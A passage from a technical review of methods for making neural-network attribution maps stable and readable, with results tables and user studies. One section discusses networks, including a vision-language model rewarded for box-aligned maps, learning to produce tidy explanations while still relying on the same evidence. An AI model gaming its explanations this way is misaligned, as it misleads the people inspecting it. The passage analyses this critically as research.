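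The penalty still helped when Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with small changes designed to alter the attribution map but keep the predicted class. Raw gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps all changed less for the retrained network than for an ordinary one on nearly every measure. The penalty protected the maps about as well as adversarial training did, and the researchers report no significant loss of accuracy. An earlier method that penalises changes in integrated gradients protected the maps best, but training took much longer and produced a less accurate network.

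A later comparison was less favourable. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), argue that readers care about which features rank highest, so they designed an attack that pushes features out of the top group. Their own training method widens the gap between the attributions $I_i$ of the $k$ top-ranked features and those of the rest, while limiting curvature:

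$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\big(I_i(x)-I_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2\lVert H(x)\rVert$$

Two features can't swap places in the attribution ranking until the gap between their scores closes. If the gap is 0.3 and the model's curvature is low enough that the gap shrinks by at most 6 per unit of distance in the input, no input change smaller than 0.05 can swap them.

The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group under this attack. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tables of personal data with 16 to 28 features, and the other two are picture datasets:

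| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Largest-eigenvalue penalty (Wang and colleagues) | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| Wider gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| Wider gaps and Hessian penalty | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 |

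The eigenvalue penalty did worse than ordinary training on two of the three tabular datasets, and it took too much computation to run on the images. A curvature penalty that needs less computation did help on images, raising the MNIST figure from 59.0 to 85.2. Curvature thus seems to matter most when there are many features of similar importance. Softening the ReLUs, by contrast, helped a lot on the tabular datasets but hardly at all on the images.

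The method with wider gaps has no outside source for which features should rank highest, and at each training step it reinforces the ranking from the step before. A network that came to rely on a shortcut early in training could therefore have a very stable map of that shortcut. The map might be faithful, but its stability would be no reason to trust the network.

### Adversarial training and smoothed feature maps

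Adversarial training looks for the small change to each picture that hurts the network most, then trains on the changed picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Adversarial training fits the network to images that have been altered to increase its loss, with no pixel value changed by more than $\epsilon$. The loss has no term for attributions, but the maps of networks trained this way are usually cleaner, as they were in Shah and colleagues' experiment with images made of stacked blocks.

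Bhusal and colleagues try to explain the connection with a model that has a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^{\top}x)$, where $H$ is now a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w^{\top}x)\,w$, and they prove that

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Low curvature and small weights keep the map stable. The bound for integrated gradients is similar but also depends on the slope of $H$ and the distance from the baseline.

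The bound is correct, but the model is too simple to show the problem. Its gradient always points along $w$, so the map has the same pattern for every picture and only its overall strength changes. The dots in a real network's map move, which no single-layer model can reproduce. The analysis supports the general idea that curvature matters, but the case for the method depends on the experiments.

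They compared three kinds of network on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette: ordinary networks, adversarially trained ones, and adversarially trained ones with an added smoothing block. The block takes the internal feature maps $A$ after the first stage of the network, blurs each with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

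$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_{\sigma}(A)\big)$$

The original feature maps stay in the sum, so the network can still use fine detail. In the table, each entry runs from ordinary training to adversarial training to adversarial training with smoothing:

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 → 79.9 → 80.3 | 90.9 → 80.5 → 80.8 | 96.3 → 70.8 → 66.6 |
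| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 → 67.7 → 66.8 | 4.8 → 54.3 → 53.9 | 1.6 → 12.2 → 13.5 |
| Sparsity, raw gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Output-side instability, raw gradient (lower is better) | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when the researchers added noise to the images, but it worsened output-side stability on all three datasets. With a Gaussian filter, the smoothing block recovered some of that stability, though hardly any on CIFAR-10, and never brought the raw gradient back to the level of an ordinary network. Other filters sometimes did. On Imagenette, a local mean filter lowered the output-side stability score to 2.52 (lower is better), compared with 2.74 for the ordinary network.

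Bhusal and colleagues take the worse output-side figures to mean that explanations fluctuate even when the scores barely move. A less worrying explanation is that the measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the scores, and adversarial training makes the scores change less. Suppose a small change to the picture alters an ordinary network's map by 40% and its scores by 2 units, a ratio of 0.2. If the same change alters an adversarially trained network's map by 20% and its scores by 0.5 units, the ratio is 0.4. The second network looks twice as unstable, although its map changed half as much. Reporting the two changes separately would show which explanation is right.

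The faithfulness results are mixed. These are the ROAD scores for the same three kinds of network, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Raw gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.31 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.38 |

Adding the smoothing block raised the raw gradient's ROAD score on every dataset, but lowered the score of integrated gradients on two of them. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score, so some of the gain may come from the maps being smoother. The comparison is also between different networks, and a network that loses accuracy quickly when pixels are removed gets a better score with the same map. A difference in scores may therefore reflect how sensitive the networks are to missing pixels.

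On Imagenette, the network with the cleanest maps misclassified a third of the pictures, while the ordinary network misclassified fewer than 4%. Most of this loss in accuracy comes from adversarial training. The main comparison doesn't include a network with the smoothing block alone, which would be the most relevant one for a developer who wants readable maps but doesn't need protection from attacks.

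### Random masking with a guarantee

Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), wrap an existing classifier in a layer of random masking. Their explanations mark each part of the picture as important or not. They call an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when more of the picture is added to the important parts. The rest of the literature uses "stability" in a different sense.

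Their first example shows how this can fail. A vision transformer classified a photograph as a goldfish with 98.72% confidence. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranked highest, the confidence was still 95.86%. Adding one more patch, 28 pixels wide, changed the prediction to axolotl.

The wrapped classifier averages the original classifier $h$ over random masks $s$, each of which keeps any given patch with probability $\lambda$:

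$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x\odot s)\big]$$

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Take two versions of a picture that differ in $d$ patches. They look different to $h$ only if the random mask keeps at least one of those patches, which happens with probability at most $\lambda d$. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the averages differ by at most $\lambda d$. The leading class can fall by that much and the runner-up can rise by that much, so the prediction can't change as long as

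$$d \le \frac{p_A-p_B}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the wrapped classifier's two highest class probabilities. With a gap of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1/8$, the limit is 3.2, so adding any three patches is safe. With $\lambda = 1/2$ the limit is 0.8, which guarantees nothing.

Adding Gaussian noise to the mask instead wouldn't work in general, because it would give deleted patches values slightly different from zero, which would let some of the deleted picture back in.

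A strong guarantee requires a small $\lambda$, which hides most of the picture. Xue and colleagues divide ImageNet pictures into 64 patches, so at $\lambda = 1/8$ the classifier receives about eight of them. When the input is an explanation that keeps only 16 patches, it receives about two. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, especially for ResNet50. A vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost much less accuracy, and the researchers describe the overall loss as small. They designed the random masks so that 64 runs of the classifier are enough to compute the average exactly, but each prediction still takes up to 64 times as much computation.

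As with retraining, the guarantee applies to the wrapped classifier, so it holds in practice only if that classifier makes the actual decisions. It also doesn't ensure that the explanation is good, since a map that marks the entire picture as important is perfectly stable.

### Tidy maps from a network that has not changed its evidence

Including the map in the training loss creates a new risk that the network may learn to produce the desired map while still using the same evidence as before. Black and colleagues proved that almost any gradients are compatible with a given set of predictions, so this is possible in principle.

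Suppose a watermark adds 5 to a classifier's score, and one input $w$ is 1 when the watermark is present and 0 when it is absent. As $w$ increases, the score rises only between $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$. The raw gradient for $w$ is therefore zero in every training picture, and penalising it would not discourage the network from relying on the watermark. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $w = 0$ would reveal the reliance, because the path crosses the steep part. This is a good reason to penalise expected gradients instead of raw ones, as Erion and colleagues do.

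A retrained network is also worth testing with an attribution method that played no part in its training, as Chen and colleagues did. On the Adult data, their full method raised the stability of the raw gradient's top features from 87.6% to 92.1%, but lowered that of integrated gradients from 71.8% to 54.0%. On MNIST, both stabilities rose.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, go further and train a model to match human annotations. Their model is a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text and writes out its reasoning first. The map estimates how much each part of the picture contributed directly to the words of the answer by way of the reasoning. The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box that marks the relevant region:

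$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{total attribution inside the box}}{\text{total attribution in the picture}}$$

The model writes eight answers to each of about 8,000 training questions, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The full reward also includes points for a correct answer and the right format.

Training with the alignment reward raised the share of attribution inside the box from 19.3% for the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to 30.1%. Training without the reward raised it to 25.3%, so the reward accounts for less than half of the gain. The reward also raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by about 1.5 percentage points, but more than half of that came from a single benchmark, which tests whether a model can spot the odd one out.

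A higher alignment score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the model was trained to raise it. The map also counts only direct contributions, and Gong and colleagues accept that it may be less faithful than slower methods. A transformer mixes information between parts of a picture as it processes them, so evidence from the background can reach the answer through positions inside the box, and the map would attribute that evidence to the box.

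The researchers ran a test that doesn't depend on the map. They added Gaussian noise either to the boxed region or to the rest of the picture, and measured accuracy on the questions. The column labels in their table appear to be out of order, because as printed, accuracy rises as the noise gets stronger. On the likelier reading, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model (accuracy without noise) | Box, weaker noise | Rest, weaker noise | Box, stronger noise | Rest, stronger noise |
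|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (70.8%) | 10.0 | 6.9 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Saliency-R1 (74.4%) | 16.4 | 8.0 | 25.5 | 15.4 |

Gong and colleagues' figures don't support their claim, on either reading of the table, that noise in the background hurt Saliency-R1 less than the original model. Noise in the box hurt Saliency-R1 more, so the trained model seems to depend more on the relevant region. It depends on the background about as much as before, even though its maps now put a smaller share of the attribution there.

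The test compares Saliency-R1 only with the original model, which had none of the extra training. Also testing the version trained without the alignment reward would show whether any change in what the model relies on came from rewarding the map or from ordinary training on the same questions.

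## Whether smoother maps help the people who read them

Every smoothing method rests on the assumption that readers get more from a clean map than from a speckled one. Researchers test this by showing maps to people, but a map can be useful in at least four senses. Readers may like it, trust the model more because of it, use it to predict what the model will do with other pictures, or use it to find a fault in the model.

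Suppose a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and a map neatly outlines the wolf. A reader may like this map and trust the classifier more. But they will wrongly predict the output for a husky standing in snow, and won't discover that the classifier doesn't use the animal.

### Liking a map and trusting the model

In their 2026 study of retrained networks, Bhusal and colleagues showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one with both adversarial training and a smoothing block. The students did not know which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose which of the three maps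 was easiest to understand.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students liked the smoothest maps best. They trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two on the datasets that supplied the pictures. The smoothing block raised the trust rating by only 0.06, so nearly all of the increase came from adversarial training. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility. The students were not asked to predict an output or find a fault.

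Doctors tend to rate heat maps highly, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, but the maps may hardly improve their decisions. In one study it covers, 35 neurosurgeons made correct diagnoses 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. When explanations prompted the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

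In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no map, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These categories overlap because one study can report several results. Maps often increased people's trust without improving their performance. The attribution method made surprisingly little difference, but the task mattered a great deal. Maps helped most when people had to work out what a model relied on, and seldom when they had to classify the images themselves.

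### Predicting what the model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether maps taught people to predict a model's outputs. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, they had about 240 people for each of three datasets, or roughly 30 for each kind of map.

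Each participant studied five pictures with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures. They did this three times. The new pictures came without maps, so that participants could not get the answer from a map. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of the visually striking parts of each picture, computed without the model.

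The three datasets posed different problems:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, and participants had to discover this.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that differ in fine details, such as veins and leaf edges.
- **Foxes.** A standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when.

Colin and colleagues divided each group's average accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. Asterisks mark scores significantly better than no map:

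| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking areas, no model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The rows for the raw gradient and SmoothGrad come close to isolating the effect of smoothing. On huskies and wolves, participants averaged 74% correct after studying SmoothGrad maps, 66% after raw maps and 62% without maps. SmoothGrad's lead over raw maps was largest in the first session (68.7% against 53.9%) and had narrowed by the third (78.0% against 73.3%), so readers of raw maps partly caught up with practice.

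Even SmoothGrad's average lead of about 8 points over the raw gradient is uncertain. Colin and colleagues report significance only against the group without maps, and integrated gradients' 9.5-point lead over that group was not significant. With groups of about the same size, SmoothGrad's smaller lead would probably not be significant either.

On the leaves, smoothing made no difference to accuracy and saved no time. Participants took 269 seconds on average with SmoothGrad maps and 213 with raw maps. Colin and colleagues suggest that noise breaks up a large area such as snow into many small patches, so readers can't tell that the whole area matters. A map of a leaf's veins has no large area to break up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the same explanation, which is plausible but came after the results and rests on one dataset of each kind.

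No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that a map shows where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, a reader still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. In support, they found that the highlighted areas of the two fox classes looked more alike than those in most maps from the other datasets. However, the areas highlighted by integrated gradients on the leaves were just as alike, with a similarity score of 0.411 against 0.378 to 0.410 for the foxes, and those maps did help. Similarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, but removing speckle doesn't show readers what the evidence was.

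The researchers also compared usefulness with deletion scores, a common stand-in for faithfulness. Maps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. Deletion scores measure faithfulness imperfectly, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is useless to readers.

### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

A person checking a model before release may have no idea what could be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to play the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These were the median ratings:

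| Model | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad gave the testers no advantage over the raw gradient. For the faultless model, testers said in about 40% of responses with SmoothGrad maps that the map highlighted the expected part of the picture, compared with 30% for raw maps. Smoothing may have made the maps more convincing without improving the decisions, although the sample is too small to be sure. The testers relied mainly on the predictions. Most noticed that the background model's maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some recommended the model anyway.

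A later study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the cue harder to suspect. The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures of other classes and required more than 85% of the predictions to switch to the cue's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

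They then measured the structural similarity of various maps. The table gives the results for the tag, from the raw gradient to SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 15% noise:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged pictures: map of the model that relies on the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.76 |
| Tagged pictures: map of the normal model, against the same ideal map | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
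| Untagged pictures: maps of the two models, against each other | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.42 → 0.41 |

Smoothing made little difference. Raw and smoothed maps both matched the tag moderately well when it was in the picture and the model relied on it, but they matched it almost as well when the model did not, so a reader could easily conclude wrongly that the model relied on the tag. For the dogs, the normal model's raw map matched the tag better than the faulty model's did. With the blurred background, neither kind of map scored above 0.30 against the ideal map, even though the model relied on the blur.

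The last row simulates a user who doesn't suspect the tag and has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. The numbers are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.3 to 0.4 is low, so a user might hope to notice the difference, but maps of two faultless networks from separate training runs can differ at least as much, and the comparison doesn't include such a pair. A user with only one model couldn't make the comparison at all.

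Their test with people supports the pessimistic conclusion more directly. They showed 200 participants a dog classifier and warned half of them about possible false cues. For the faulty model, the median recommendation was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people hesitate but not reject the model. The median fell below 3 only when warned participants saw an explanation that measures reliance on concepts named by the user. No group saw raw maps, so we can't tell from this test whether smoothing helped or hurt.

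Other evidence is more encouraging, but it comes from automatic tests. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a classifier learned to rely on a planted marker. On pictures without the marker, Grad-CAM still peaked where the marker usually appeared 92% of the time, against 56% for the raw gradient. That could alert a user who had never seen the marker, if it always appeared in the same place and the user wondered why an empty corner was bright.

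### What recent user studies leave open

The user studies from 2026 do not isolate smoothing from other differences. Bhusal and colleagues changed the network as well as its maps. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that people preferred their shape-based maps to standard methods, but the comparisons included neither the raw gradient nor SmoothGrad. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), 43 people with machine-learning experience were given SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps, ideal maps or none, but no group saw raw maps.

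Evidence on whether grouping pixels into regions helps is similarly indirect. Müller describes an experiment in which people had to name a picture's class from its highlighted parts alone. They did better with XRAI's regions when a single object defined the class, and better with Grad-CAM's when the class was a complex scene. The two methods differ in much more than how they group pixels, so these results can't be attributed to the grouping alone.

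In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw maps from one attribution method, either with or without a single refinement. They said which object in the picture the model was detecting and rated their confidence. The study did not test smoothing, but repeating it with SmoothGrad at several noise levels would show whether smoothing made people more accurate or only more confident.

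### When a map confirms what the reader expected

A plausible but unfaithful map is dangerous because it gives readers a reason to stop looking for faults. Suppose one in five animal classifiers relies on a watermark instead of the animal. A faithful method highlights the animal for 90% of sound classifiers and 10% of faulty ones. If the map highlights the animal, the chance that the classifier is faulty falls from 20% to about 3%.

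Suppose another method highlights the animal 90% of the time whichever classifier it explains, much as an edge detector would. Its map therefore leaves the chance of a fault at 20%. But a reader who believes the method is faithful will put the chance at 3% and may approve the classifier without testing it, whereas a speckled map would have left them unsure.

In several studies in Müller's review, people tended to infer that a model was right when its map highlighted informative areas, and maps could make them agree with the model more often without making them more accurate. In one experiment, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Another study suggested that maps that are easier to use may also be more persuasive, leading people to copy the model's errors. Expertise did not reliably protect people from being misled. Maps led doctors to see disease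 in normal images, and some AI developers stopped looking for faults once a few examples seemed to show one.

The effect does not always appear. When people guessed the ages of faces with a model's help, they were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones, perhaps because they paid the maps little attention. There is also no direct evidence that averaging over noise makes readers overconfident. The risk is greater when a map reflects the network less, and a SmoothGrad map at moderate noise still reflects it far more than an edge detector does.

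### A faithful map that nobody can read

Defenders of smoothing reply that a map nobody can read is uninformative, however faithful it is. As an extreme example, Colin and colleagues describe a list of all of a classifier's parameters, which would be a complete explanation but useless to any reader. They expect the most useful explanations to be somewhat less complete so that people can understand them.

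Their wolf experiment supports this reply. After the first session, people who had studied raw gradient maps predicted the model's output correctly 53.9% of the time, no better than people who had seen no maps (55.7%). The maps contained exact information about the network, but the participants could not yet use it. Among all the methods on that dataset, the simplest maps, measured by how well the images compressed, were also the most useful.

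But a readable map still has to contain information about the model. The maps of visually striking areas didn't help on any dataset, and on two of the three they did worse than showing no map. Readers also differ in how much detail they can use. Müller cites a study of bone fractures in which radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, and the more expert radiologists were the ones who benefited.
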